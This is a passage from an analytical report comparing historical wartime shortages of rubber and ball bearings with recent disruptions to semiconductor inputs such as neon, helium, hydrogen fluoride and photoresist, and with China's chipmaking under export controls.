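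The government also cut demand for rubber by rationing petrol nationwide and setting a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. Both measures were mainly meant to spare the tyres on 27 million cars, since the country as a whole had plenty of petrol. Rubber consumption fell by half in 1942.

### Why the stockpile was so small

In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, warned that a cutoff of rubber from Southeast Asia would quickly cause an acute shortage. He proposed subsidies for 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, which he thought would yield about 71,400 tons a year. Congress did not fund guayule until March 1942. The plant takes four years to mature, and growers ploughed most of it under before it produced much rubber.

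Field blames much of the delay on Jesse Jones, a Texan banker and property developer who controlled the government's main lending agency. Jones's buyers would not pay more than 18.5 cents a pound. In the summer of 1941 he refused to pay for rail transport from San Francisco, so ships carried the rubber through the Panama Canal to New York and made fewer trips to Asia. When a warehouse fire destroyed more than 15,000 tons of rubber that October, he reportedly said it was a good thing they had it insured.

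After the war, Jones argued that higher bids would only have made growers hold out for better prices. A cartel did restrict exports, so his concern was reasonable. But the growers had a lot of idle capacity, and Jones himself had told Roosevelt in 1940 that they were "extremely anxious to sell".

### Making rubber from alcohol and oil

The main synthetic rubber was GR-S, short for Government Rubber-Styrene. Chemical plants stirred three parts of butadiene, a gas, and one part of styrene, a liquid, into soapy water under pressure. Added chemicals started a reaction that joined the small molecules into long, flexible chains. Workers curdled the resulting milky liquid, then washed and dried the rubber. Tyre makers mixed it with natural rubber and carbon black, a fine soot that toughens rubber, and heated the mixture with sulphur.

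The basic chemistry was already known. German firms made the same rubber under the name Buna-S, and Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights through an exchange of patents. Several companies made styrene commercially. Butadiene was harder to obtain because it had no other commercial use, so the government could not divert it from less important customers the way it had diverted steel and aluminium from car makers.

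Butadiene can come from petroleum or from alcohol. Standard's plan, whose basic design was ready in November 1940, relied entirely on petroleum, although its preferred process was untested. Jones cancelled the plan in February 1941, saying that no extraordinary emergency justified expensive plants. His office claimed that the rubber stockpile would last three years. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

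The first one opened in April 1943. By then the War Production Board had added alcohol to the programme. Three large alcohol plants began work that year and soon produced far more than their rated capacity. The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944, and their output was consistently below their rated capacity.

Synthetic rubber output in the United States rose very quickly once the butadiene plants were open. By the end of June 1944 the country had made 425,360 tons of butadiene, 76 per cent of it from alcohol. That was enough for about 570,000 tons of GR-S synthetic rubber. Wartime production of synthetic rubber totaled 1.34 million tons, so more than half must have come in roughly the last 14 months of the war.

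Field thinks the government should have concentrated on alcohol from the beginning. Alcohol plants were simpler and cheaper to build, and American farms had large surpluses to supply them. Petroleum was cheaper in the long run, which suited Standard because it hoped to sell its refinery by-products after the war. Field doubts that the war effort needed butadiene from petroleum at all.

### Why factories still needed natural rubber

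GR-S was less plastic and less sticky than natural rubber, so it was harder to shape and bond. It also gave off more heat when it flexed. This heat mattered most in the tyres of aircraft and heavy lorries, which carry large loads and can fail if they overheat. Aircraft tyres used only natural rubber, and manufacturers had to add some natural rubber to almost everything else.

In 1942 technical advisers told a committee led by the financier Bernard Baruch that natural rubber would make up just 10 per cent of requirements. By the end of the war, the share was about 30 per cent. If the country had been unable to get any more natural rubber after 1944, the 93,650 tons in stock at the end of that year would have supported total rubber consumption at the 1944 rate for almost 16 months at a 10 per cent share, but only about five months at 30 per cent. Making more synthetic rubber in the new plants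 would not have extended that time.

Blending slowed the tyre factories too. Mixtures took longer to mill and needed up to a third more labour than natural rubber alone. From January to August 1944, milling capacity limited the output of all American rubber products. The industry then ran short of workers and, in the first half of 1945, of carbon black. Meanwhile, stocks of synthetic rubber that no one could use piled up.

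### A production miracle or a near failure

People who call the synthetic rubber programme a miracle have good evidence. In 1944 the United States consumed 91 per cent as much rubber as in 1941, although it had lost nearly all its old supply less than three years earlier. It also built 51 chemical plants in the middle of the war, which few other countries could have done so quickly.

Field's case rests mainly on 1943. The Baruch committee had planned for 400,000 tons of GR-S that year, and the plants delivered less than half. They also competed with other war programmes for boilers, valves, heat exchangers and stainless steel. Some of the petroleum that could be made into butadiene could also be used for aviation fuel. In 1945 the War Production Board forecast that the United States would run out of natural rubber in 1946 if it invaded Japan.

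Field goes further and argues that the shortage probably made a successful invasion of France in 1943 impossible. He uses the rise in rubber consumption from 1943 to 1944, about 222,000 tons, as a rough measure of what the invasion required. Even if the army had emptied the stockpile a year earlier, it would have been about 83,000 tons short. But consumption rose partly because more synthetic rubber was available, so the increase may overstate the invasion's needs. Landing craft were also scarce.

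The Board's rubber director claimed in November 1945 that a lack of rubber equipment had delayed no military operation. That is also hard to accept in full, because in 1944 the army was stripping tyres from vehicles at home to send to Europe. The programme looks like a remarkable feat of construction that began at least a year too late.

### Would a stockpile have been enough?

Field estimates that the United States could have avoided the synthetic rubber programme by buying more natural rubber before the war. The programme produced about 3 billion pounds of rubber during the war. The same weight of natural rubber would have cost $780 million, made up of $600 million for the rubber itself at 20 cents a pound, $160 million for handling and $20 million for storage. The synthetic plants cost about $700 million to build and $2 million a day to run, for a total of $2.16 billion over two years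 of operation.

Stockpiling would have cost well below what the synthetic programme did even if heavy buying had raised the price of rubber to 30 cents for three years. The stockpile would have cost $300 million more, and American industry would have paid about $525 million extra for its ordinary supplies, assuming it kept using rubber at the high 1941 rate. The total would have been about $1.6 billion.

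Field's handling cost may be too high. He uses a charge of $120 a ton for moving rubber in and out of a warehouse, which equals 20 years of storage at his rent of 50 cents a ton per month. If the real charge was $1.20 a ton, the stockpile would have cost only about $620 million.

Quantity and timing are bigger problems for the argument. The extra 1.34 million tons is 1.3 times all the rubber the United States imported in 1941, when ships were already scarce. The plantations could have grown more, but the government would probably have had to start buying by 1939. Rubber keeps for only three to five years, so the government would also have had to keep sending its oldest stock to factories and replacing it.

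Field can match the stockpile to the war because he knows when the war ended. Officials in 1939 did not know how long it would last, and a reserve that ran out in 1945 would have been little help if the war had continued until 1947. Unlike a stockpile, the synthetic rubber plants could keep producing, and they became the basis of a peacetime industry, a benefit that Field's comparison leaves out.

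A smaller stockpile is easier to justify. In June 1941 the Office of Production Management, a forerunner of the War Production Board, set a stockpile target of 1.2 million tons. Meeting it would have added about 566,000 tons to the April 1942 peak. That addition alone was six times the stock left at the end of 1944. The country would still have needed synthetic rubber, but it would have had much more natural rubber to blend with it and more time to build the plants.

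### The raids on Schweinfurt

A ball bearing lets a shaft turn on hard steel balls that roll between two rings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt* counts 47 bearings in an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, 90 in a large searchlight and more than 1,000 in a typical aircraft engine. American planners therefore hoped to cripple many kinds of weapon by destroying a few factories. Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bombers, dismissed such objectives as "panacea targets", according to the magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*.

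Plants in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, according to an estimate in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), which drew on German company records and interviews with managers. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked the plants and 36 did not return. The town's September output was 35 per cent of its level before the raid. If factories elsewhere kept up their production, Germany lost about a third of its bearing output that month.

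A second raid, on 14 October, caused more damage, but the attackers lost 62 of their 228 bombers. Allied analysts believed the raid had destroyed more than half of Germany's bearing capacity, but *The Army Air Forces in World War II* puts the damage to machines at only 10 per cent. Of the 1,122 high-explosive bombs, 88 hit factory buildings, and a bomb that brings down a roof often leaves the machine tools underneath working.

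American bombers did not return for four months because their losses without fighter escorts were too high. Some commanders also thought no further raids were needed. By the autumn of 1944, Germany was making as many bearings as before the raids. The Survey found "no evidence" that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

### How Germany replaced the lost bearings

German firms' large stocks of bearings covered the first weeks after the raids. Harrison and Voth (2025) add in *War of attrition* that supplies had been more than adequate beforehand, so officials could reserve what was left for weapons.

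Engineers redesigned equipment to use fewer ball bearings or different kinds. In many places they could use a plain bearing, a smooth sleeve that holds a turning shaft. Plain bearings usually cause more friction, but any competent machine shop can make them.

The government also appointed an official with unlimited power to requisition workers and materials. He repaired the Schweinfurt plants and moved part of the industry elsewhere. This was possible because workers could put the surviving machines back into use in another building. But Harrison and Voth report that moving 4,100 German factories of all kinds in the year to November 1944 took more than 70 per cent of the available construction materials. Small, scattered factories were also less efficient and depended more on the railways.

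During the war, the magazine Time reported that Germany relied on the Swedish firm SKF for more than half of the ball bearings it needed. Golson (2011), in *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?*, put direct Swedish exports at about 10 per cent of German supply and 15 per cent of British supply. Time's figure may be higher partly because it included bearings made by SKF's affiliates inside Germany. Golson's figure is the better guide to what Germany would have lost if Sweden had stopped exporting, and it suggests that Swedish exports helped but could not have replaced Schweinfurt.

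A small share can still include the parts that are hardest to replace, and the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets* describes the Swedish exports as vitally important. The Allies pressed Sweden to stop the exports from the spring of 1944. According to The Local's *‘Swedish shipments to Nazis may have been ransom for captured Swedes’*, SKF did not agree to stop all deliveries until October, a month after one of its directors had told affiliates to hand their stocks to the German authorities. Switzerland was another possible source, and Harrison and Voth note that the Allied blockade could not stop Sweden or Switzerland from selling war materials to Germany.

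### Olson's case against the indispensable good

The economist Mancur Olson drew a general lesson from Schweinfurt in 1962. According to a VoxEU column on his work, American planners had assumed that German industry needed a fixed amount of bearings. Olson pointed out that much of the supply went to uses where a plain bearing would have worked. Germany could still meet the much smaller group of essential uses, and it then moved workers and capital from less important tasks to rebuild what it had lost.

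In his view, whether a good is a necessity depends on how people use it, and most goods have some uses that a rich society can give up. He tested the idea on British food. Before the war, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their early wartime rate, yet people ate about as many calories as before. Farmers ploughed up grassland, and households ate more bread and potatoes and less sugar, fruit and fish.

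Mark Harrison and Stephen Broadberry go further and call the concept of a strategic commodity an illusion, according to the column *Free exchange*.

Schweinfurt is weaker support for this than it appears, because Germany never came close to losing all its bearings. Half the industry was elsewhere, most of the machines survived, and the attackers did not return for four months. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports the Survey's opinion that prompt further raids might have made the shortage critical. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) includes a 1945 interrogation in which a senior German, apparently the armaments minister Albert Speer, named bearings among the targets whose destruction could have left Germany defenceless. Harrison and Voth caution that German officials had little reason to be candid after the war, but the American investigators could check their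 statements against the factory records.

A shortage of a few special bearings could also delay an important new weapon without changing the national production total. Another German, in EUCMH's *The Effects of Allied Bombing of Germany* (2022), recalled that a lack of bearings, fuel and some metal parts had held up the development of jet aircraft. The Survey blames the jet delays mainly on the air force and Hitler, so bearings were probably a minor cause.

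Olson accepted that substitution has limits. He thought an economy could adapt if it was rich enough to have many inessential uses for a good and lost only part of the supply. He made an exception for German synthetic fuel, which was already a substitute for the oil Germany lacked. Output from the synthetic plants fell from 310,000 tons a month when the attacks on them began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons that September. The largest plant, at Leuna, could not be divided among small workshops. Repair crews repeatedly got it running again within days, but the bombers came back. They dropped about 18,300 tons of bombs on Leuna alone, compared with 12,000 tons in the whole campaign against bearings.

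The damage spread to products the planners had not targeted. Germany's biggest synthetic rubber plant needed hydrogen from Leuna, and by the end of 1944 the country's synthetic rubber output had fallen to a sixth of its peak. The same complexes supplied nitrogen, which is needed to make explosives, and the army ended up filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

The American rubber shortage fits Olson's argument for about a year. Pleasure driving was inessential, and stopping much of it saved an enormous amount of rubber. After that, the country still needed a source of natural rubber for aircraft tyres, which rationing could not provide. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, takes a similar view of both world wars, arguing that modern economies are resilient and that attacks on them work slowly but can be powerful in the end.

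For AI chips, Olson's argument depends on how much of each input goes to other customers. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, a government could have diverted many advanced logic wafers from other products, but almost no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Olson was also explaining how a country protects its most important production after losing supplies, whereas a mobilization for compute would have to multiply that production.

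### The conditions for coping

Both countries turned to substitutes that already existed. American companies could start from a known recipe for GR-S, and German engineers had long used plain bearings. Even so, the first butadiene plant did not open until 16 months after Pearl Harbor, and the untested petroleum process caused some of the worst delays. A country that first had to develop a substitute would have waited longer.

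The stocks were useful because they lasted until replacements arrived, though the American stock barely did. At the 1941 rate of use, natural rubber would have run out around February 1943, two months before the first butadiene plant opened and about a year before the big petroleum plants did. The United States made it last by cutting consumption by half. Germany needed less time because it was mostly repairing and moving machines it already had.

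Both countries also kept some of their original supply. The United States could still import rubber from Ceylon, Liberia and Latin America, and Germany still had its other bearing factories and imports from Sweden. Neither case shows what happens when an economy loses every source of an input that it cannot make.

Finally, the substitutes could be worse than the originals and still be adequate for most uses. A lorry on poor tyres can deliver its load at 35 miles an hour. Inferior substitutes were not adequate where standards were higher. Bearings that British and German firms made from domestic materials instead of Swedish steel failed much more often, according to Naked Capitalism's *The Economics of Neutrality in World War II* (2019), and the Royal Air Force had to ground many aircraft as a result. Photoresist for leading-edge chips is more like an aircraft bearing than a tyre, because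 a slightly inferior batch can ruin the wafers and contaminate the scanner.

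## Interruptions of chip inputs since 2019

Chipmakers have lost access to several inputs since 2019, some for a few weeks and one for most of 2026. No leading-edge fab is reported to have closed as a result. But none of these losses was as complete as the American loss of rubber in 1942, and suppliers in friendly countries usually made up the shortfall.

A surge in demand can also cause a shortage. It raises the price while the quantity sold holds steady or grows, whereas a cut in supply raises the price and reduces the quantity sold. The memory shortage of 2026 comes mainly from a surge in demand. Manufacturers shipped slightly more DRAM in the third quarter than a year earlier, but the average price had risen about 4.5-fold. Nittobo's glass cloth is also scarce because customers want more than the company can weave. Such shortages are evidence of how slowly output grows even with open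 trade, but cuts in supply are better evidence of how long fabs can keep running without an input.

### Japan's controls on three chemicals

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that its companies would need a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. The chemicals were photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (used largely in flexible displays). Japan accused South Korea of lax controls on the resale of sensitive goods, while news media interpreted the move as retaliation for Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

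Japan's share of Korean imports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and polyimide depends on how narrowly one defines the products. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, use broad customs categories and find shares of 88, 32 and 21 per cent respectively in 2018. Korean industry figures for early 2019, reported in The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*, are 92, 44 and 94 per cent. The polyimide figures probably differ so much because the customs category includes many products that Japan did not restrict.

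Japan made less than 5 per cent of the world's hydrogen fluoride but reportedly about 70 per cent of what chipmakers used for etching, according to *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019). Japanese firms bought much of the crude chemical from China and removed traces of arsenic, phosphorus and other elements that can ruin a chip.

Korean chipmakers typically held one to two months of materials, according to the Vietnamese news site SGGP, and the industry feared that a licence might take three months. Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea with its exports of similar products and to other countries. In the third quarter of 2019 the export value was 96.8 per cent lower than the comparison predicted (a difference of −3.44 in natural logarithms). Total photoresist exports hardly changed, because the controls covered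 only EUV photoresist, which made up less than 1 per cent of the category by quantity.

Korean buyers turned to the United States and Taiwan for hydrogen fluoride and asked a domestic producer, Foosung, for more. Samsung reportedly bought EUV photoresist from a plant in Belgium, and the value of Korean photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in one quarter. But the plant belonged to a joint venture between Japan's JSR and imec, a Belgian research centre, so Samsung still depended on a Japanese supplier. In an earlier version of their paper, Makioka and Zhang (2023) found that Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6 per cent after the controls, and they raise the possibility that some of it went on to South Korea.

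Eleven Myanmar's *South Korean firms suddenly scrambling* (2019), a reprint from the Japan News, reported no noticeable effect on production after one month. Japan began approving some shipments that August, and in December it allowed three-year licences for some photoresist. South Korea's chip exports did fall late in the year, but world demand for memory was falling too, and Makioka and Zhang call this evidence inconclusive.

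They also estimate that imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 per cent in the third quarter, and suggest that firms paused purchases because they lacked chemicals. The slump in memory chip sales is at least as likely a cause, since sales at the three leading memory makers had dropped by more than 30 per cent. Dutch machines cost about $17 million each on average, so a few postponed deliveries could change a quarter's total considerably.

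### Neon from Ukraine

DUV lithography machines use lasers that contain neon. Ukraine's two main neon producers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped work in March 2022, after Russia invaded. TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022) puts their share of the world's chip-grade neon at 45 to 54 per cent. CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production* gives Ukraine's share of American chipmakers' neon supply as 90 per cent.

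The world figure looks about right. According to SPIE, a professional society for optics, the two firms together had been making 25,000 to 35,000 cubic metres a month. That is roughly 270 to 380 tonnes a year, when chipmakers worldwide used about 540 tonnes. Even if some of the gas went to other customers, the two plants could have met around half of the industry's needs.

Chipmakers' stocks ranged from 1 to 12 months, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research service, and smaller companies tended to hold less. The industry had also had a warning in 2014, when the price of neon rose by 600 per cent during the fighting. Goodman and colleagues report that firms paid the higher price and recycled as much as they could. Some then found other suppliers, and Ukraine lost about 20 per cent of the world market. Yet Ukraine still supplied nearly all of America's chip-grade neon in 2022,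 according to DeCarlo and Goodman of the US International Trade Commission. The American market for such laser gases was worth only about $40 million, which gave companies little reason to build a spare plant.

Replacement neon came from places that already separated gases from air. Steelworks do this to obtain oxygen and can recover neon as a by-product. China was already a large supplier, and a South Korean steelmaker had set up new production in January 2022, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry. Russia worsened the shortage that summer by restricting its own exports.

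The loss had little visible effect on the industry's sales. In *Hurricane Helene and the Great Quartz Shortage Threat* (2024), the research firm TechInsights found that even the industry's worst past supply disasters had no material effect on annual sales growth. Sales are an imperfect measure of output, because a shortage can raise prices and a yearly total can hide several bad months.

### Quartz from North Carolina

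In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene closed both companies' quartz operations at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, the main source of quartz for wafer makers' crucibles. The larger company, Sibelco, had only minor damage and its finished stock was unharmed, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. About two weeks after the storm, Sibelco said it had restarted production and shipments.

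Buyers therefore had little time to look for other sources, and the closure had no visible effect on chip output. The mines reopened too soon for anyone to learn how long the industry could manage without them.

### China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024. It extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths in April 2025 and announced much broader rules that October. In November 2025 it suspended the broader rules and the ban on gallium and germanium for about a year.

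China supplied almost all gallium, but most users keep their stocks secret. Prices outside China rose sharply, and some metal reportedly still reached American buyers through other countries. AI accelerator output is a poor measure of the damage because gallium is used mainly in other kinds of chips. Rare earths matter more to chipmaking machines, whose motors contain rare-earth magnets. In a rare-earth shortage, a fab that already had its machines might notice no effect for years, while the firms that build new ones ran short.

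### Helium from Qatar

The helium shortage of 2026 is the most informative case, because the cut was large, lasted for months and came while chip demand was booming. Fabs use helium to cool wafers, and no other gas does this as well at a reasonable price. By late March, attacks during the Iran war had stalled production at Qatar's Ras Laffan gas plant, according to TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar shipped its helium.

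Qatar had supplied about a third of the world's helium and a much larger share of Asia's. It accounted for 64.7 per cent of South Korea's helium imports in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Its share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports had risen from 46 per cent to nearly 88 per cent in four years, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao 2026), so Taiwanese buyers had become more dependent on one country even after the neon shortage.

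Estimates of helium stocks varied widely. Tom's Hardware quotes a consultant who thought chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply, while Firstpost (2026) reported at the end of March that Samsung and SK hynix had four to six months' worth. Even by the higher estimate, stocks alone would have run out by the end of September. But in November, with Qatari supplies still missing, a chemist told Marketplace (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026) that she had heard of no plants shutting down.

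The fabs must therefore have found other helium or used less. By July the United States had become the leading helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Suppliers also tend to ration helium by importance, so chipmakers get it before buyers of party balloons (Fortune 2026).

Recycling also helped. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. A fab that recovers 80 per cent has to buy 20 units for every 100 it uses, so a tank holding one month's use would last five months. At 90 per cent, the fab has to buy 10 units, and the tank would last ten months.

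The helium shortage was a minor problem for most fabs. Nippon Sanso, a Japanese gas company, raised its helium prices by more than 30 per cent (Chiang 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*), but TechInsights saw little effect on chipmakers' costs. Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. Any loss of output would be hard to detect in chip prices, because memory was already scarce. IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* cites an analyst who expected a long shortage to make firms favour AI chips over less profitable ones, so AI chip output could stay steady while other chips became scarcer.

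Russia restricted helium exports in April and China temporarily banned them in July, both to protect domestic users. The United States is the world's largest helium producer, but it finished selling off its federal helium system in 2024. In October 2026 the Energy Department put helium on its list of critical materials (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

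### How a fab qualifies a new material

A buyer that finds another supplier still has to qualify the new supplier's product. There is no standard procedure for this, according to EESemi's *Qualifying a New Process or Product*, a reference guide for chip engineers. Each change needs its own plan, and the finished chips must be as good and reliable as before.

When a fab wants to switch to another company's hydrogen fluoride, engineers first list the ways the new acid could cause a failure, such as leaving metal on the wafer or etching too fast. Chemists then measure the impurities in several batches, since one good sample could be luck. They also have to check the containers and pipes, because contamination can come from handling or the fab's machines as well as from the material itself (Vazhaeparambil, *Material Qualification for Yield Improvement and Cost Saving*).

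The fab next tries the acid on test wafers that carry no product. If the results are good, engineers split a batch of real wafers into two groups, treat one with the old acid and the other with the new, and send both through the remaining steps. They then compare how many chips from each group work and how well the chips perform.

Some defects appear only with use, so engineers run sample chips at high temperature and voltage, often for 1,000 hours. Important customers may want to see the results before they accept the change. The fab then tries the acid on a few machines and checks for problems before using it everywhere.

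Most of the delay comes from waiting for wafers. A wafer takes about three months to pass through a leading-edge fab, and the 1,000 hours add another six weeks, so one complete trial takes four to five months. A failure near the end can double that. The fab can test several suppliers' products at the same time and move trial wafers to the front of each queue, but moving them ahead delays other wafers.

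A government in a hurry could tell fabs to skip some of the supplier approval process. The risk is considerable, because even an approved supplier can send a bad batch. A bad batch of photoresist once cost TSMC about half a billion dollars, according to Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers*. The risk might still be worth taking for a country with no other supply.

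### Gases compared with engineered inputs

Helium from Texas can replace helium from Qatar if it is pure enough, and instruments can do most of the purity testing before the gas reaches a wafer. A new photoresist has to suit a fab's own machines and process steps, so the only convincing test is to make chips with it.

| Input | Can fabs recycle it? | Can they store it? | What replaced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
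| Helium | Yes, 80–90% at TSMC | For weeks or months | Helium from other countries |
| Neon | Yes | Stocks of 1–12 months | Neon from other air-separation plants |
| EUV photoresist | No | For a limited time, because it deteriorates | JSR's product from Belgium |
| Scanner parts | Repair only | Yes, if the fab bought spares | No comparable case |

Hydrogen fluoride falls somewhere between the gases and photoresist. Many countries make this simple compound, but only a few firms could purify it well enough for advanced chips. The same may be true of other chemicals that look like commodities in trade statistics.

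The 2011 earthquake in Japan gives a better idea of what happens when buyers lose an engineered input. It badly damaged production at Renesas, effectively the only source of certain chips for Japanese cars. Goodman and colleagues report that switching to other producers took several months, and that output at Toyota, Nissan and Honda suffered for several months. This happened even though the carmakers had plenty of money and a friendly government, and Renesas wanted to supply them.

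No such accident has yet cut off the supply of mirrors or light sources for EUV scanners. Governments have deliberately kept EUV machines from China, but this did not interrupt an existing supply, because Chinese chipmakers never had any.

### Losing several inputs at once

A blockade of the United States would be harder to survive than any of these interruptions. Buyers could replace Ukraine's neon and Qatar's helium because other countries sold the same gases. Japan had far more leverage, since three of its firms controlled roughly 90 per cent of EUV photoresist, according to The Japan Times (2019). But it kept approving shipments, so no one learned how long Samsung could have lasted without them.

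Two of the cuts also came when fabs needed smaller amounts of inputs, because memory demand was weak in 2019 and weakened again in the second half of 2022. A country mobilizing for compute would instead be trying to run every fab at full capacity.

The United States is well placed in helium and quartz, but it would lack other things that helped in these cases. For instance, it was one of the countries that sold South Korea more hydrogen fluoride in 2019, but it also imports the chemical. Trade figures in Goodman and colleagues' paper imply that Mexico supplied about 90 per cent of those imports by value in 2018.

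The Iran war came closest to threatening many inputs at once. South Korea's government reviewed 14 materials and types of equipment whose supply depended heavily on the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware. They included bromine, 90 per cent of which came from Israel. But South Korea could trade with the United States, Japan and Europe throughout.

Losing many inputs at once would also make each replacement harder to qualify. If a fab changes one chemical and fewer chips work, engineers know which chemical to suspect. If it changes ten, the fault could lie in any of them or in a combination, and there are 1,024 possible combinations of old and new versions. Careful experiments can find the cause without testing every combination, but engineers would need enough of the old chemicals to make wafers for comparison. A blockaded fab would therefore have to save some of its remaining stock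 for tests.

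## China's attempt to build a chip supply chain under export controls

Since 2018, the United States and its allies have closed more and more of the chip supply chain to China. The United States has never had to run its own fabs under a blockade, so China is the closest current test of whether a large country can expand compute without the leading foreign suppliers. By one estimate, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will nearly double its output of accelerators in 2026. But Chinese fabs make their best chips with Dutch lithography scanners and imported photoresist, and Huawei's output for the year would be less than 4 per cent of the compute that NVIDIA ships.

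### What the controls cover

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV scanners to China. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). In 2019 the United States barred American companies from dealing with Huawei without a licence. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020. In 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines, and Dutch rules later covered some of the better DUV scanners. The United States added HBM to its controls in December 2024.

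These controls have large gaps. Some apply only to named companies, so other Chinese firms can still buy the same machines. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that non-American toolmakers' sales to restricted companies had fallen only slightly by early 2025. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department responded with a rule that requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

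A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further. It would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners, the best kind of DUV machine, to five Chinese chipmakers and stop suppliers from servicing the machines those firms already own. If allied governments didn't adopt similar rules within 150 days, the United States would apply its own to their companies, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that on 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government's opposition.

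### State money and a guaranteed market

China has responded to the export controls mainly by spending money. The third round of its national chip fund, the Big Fund, has $47.5 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the government is redirecting it towards lithography and design software. The total is about 0.25 per cent of one year's Chinese GDP, and the fund will spend it over several years. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year alone. Local governments, banks and companies add a great deal to the Big Fund, but the combined effort is still large-scale industrial policy rather than wartime mobilization.

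The government has also created a market for Chinese machines. Since the end of 2025, fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers. This may matter as much as the subsidies, because toolmakers need customers to run their machines to find out what is wrong with them, and Chinese fabs used to avoid local scanners. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch one on in its fab, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 study by AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

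### How repeated exposures replace EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no EUV scanners. It prints its finest layers with immersion DUV scanners, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, about 14 times that of EUV, and one exposure can't print lines closer together than about 80 nanometres.

A fab can place lines 40 nanometres apart by splitting the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. It can also deposit a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, which leaves two narrow walls in its place. These techniques are called multi-patterning. They are well established, and TSMC used them when it began 7-nanometre production in 2018.

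Every extra pass means more coating, exposing, etching, cleaning and measuring, and the new lines have to land exactly between the old ones. If a chip has 20 fine layers and each pass leaves 99.5 per cent of the chips undamaged, 90 per cent survive with one EUV exposure per layer, but 67 per cent survive with four DUV passes per layer. Because the DUV process also takes four times as many exposures, each exposure produces less than a fifth as many good chips. The lower price of DUV scanners offsets part of the loss, since an immersion DUV scanner costs nearly $90 million and an advanced EUV scanner more than $200 million.

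SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process produces substantially fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC's equivalents. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend, Huawei's AI accelerator, takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. The longer cycle also slows learning. If engineers have to wait for finished chips before changing the process, they can try three successive changes in two years, compared with eight at TSMC.

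SMIC has still made progress. N+3, its newest process in volume production, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for NVIDIA's Rubin. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that confirmed the rise in density but found the chip much less efficient than foreign rivals. SMIC has also tried to make 5-nanometre chips, apparently without achieving a viable yield so far.

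In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That is growth of about a third a year, far slower than the near-fivefold rise in TSMC's packaging capacity in two years. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML. SMIC's record is good evidence of how much a skilled fab can do with machines it already owns, but weaker evidence that China could build another such fab without ASML.

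### Huawei's accelerators and the memory they need

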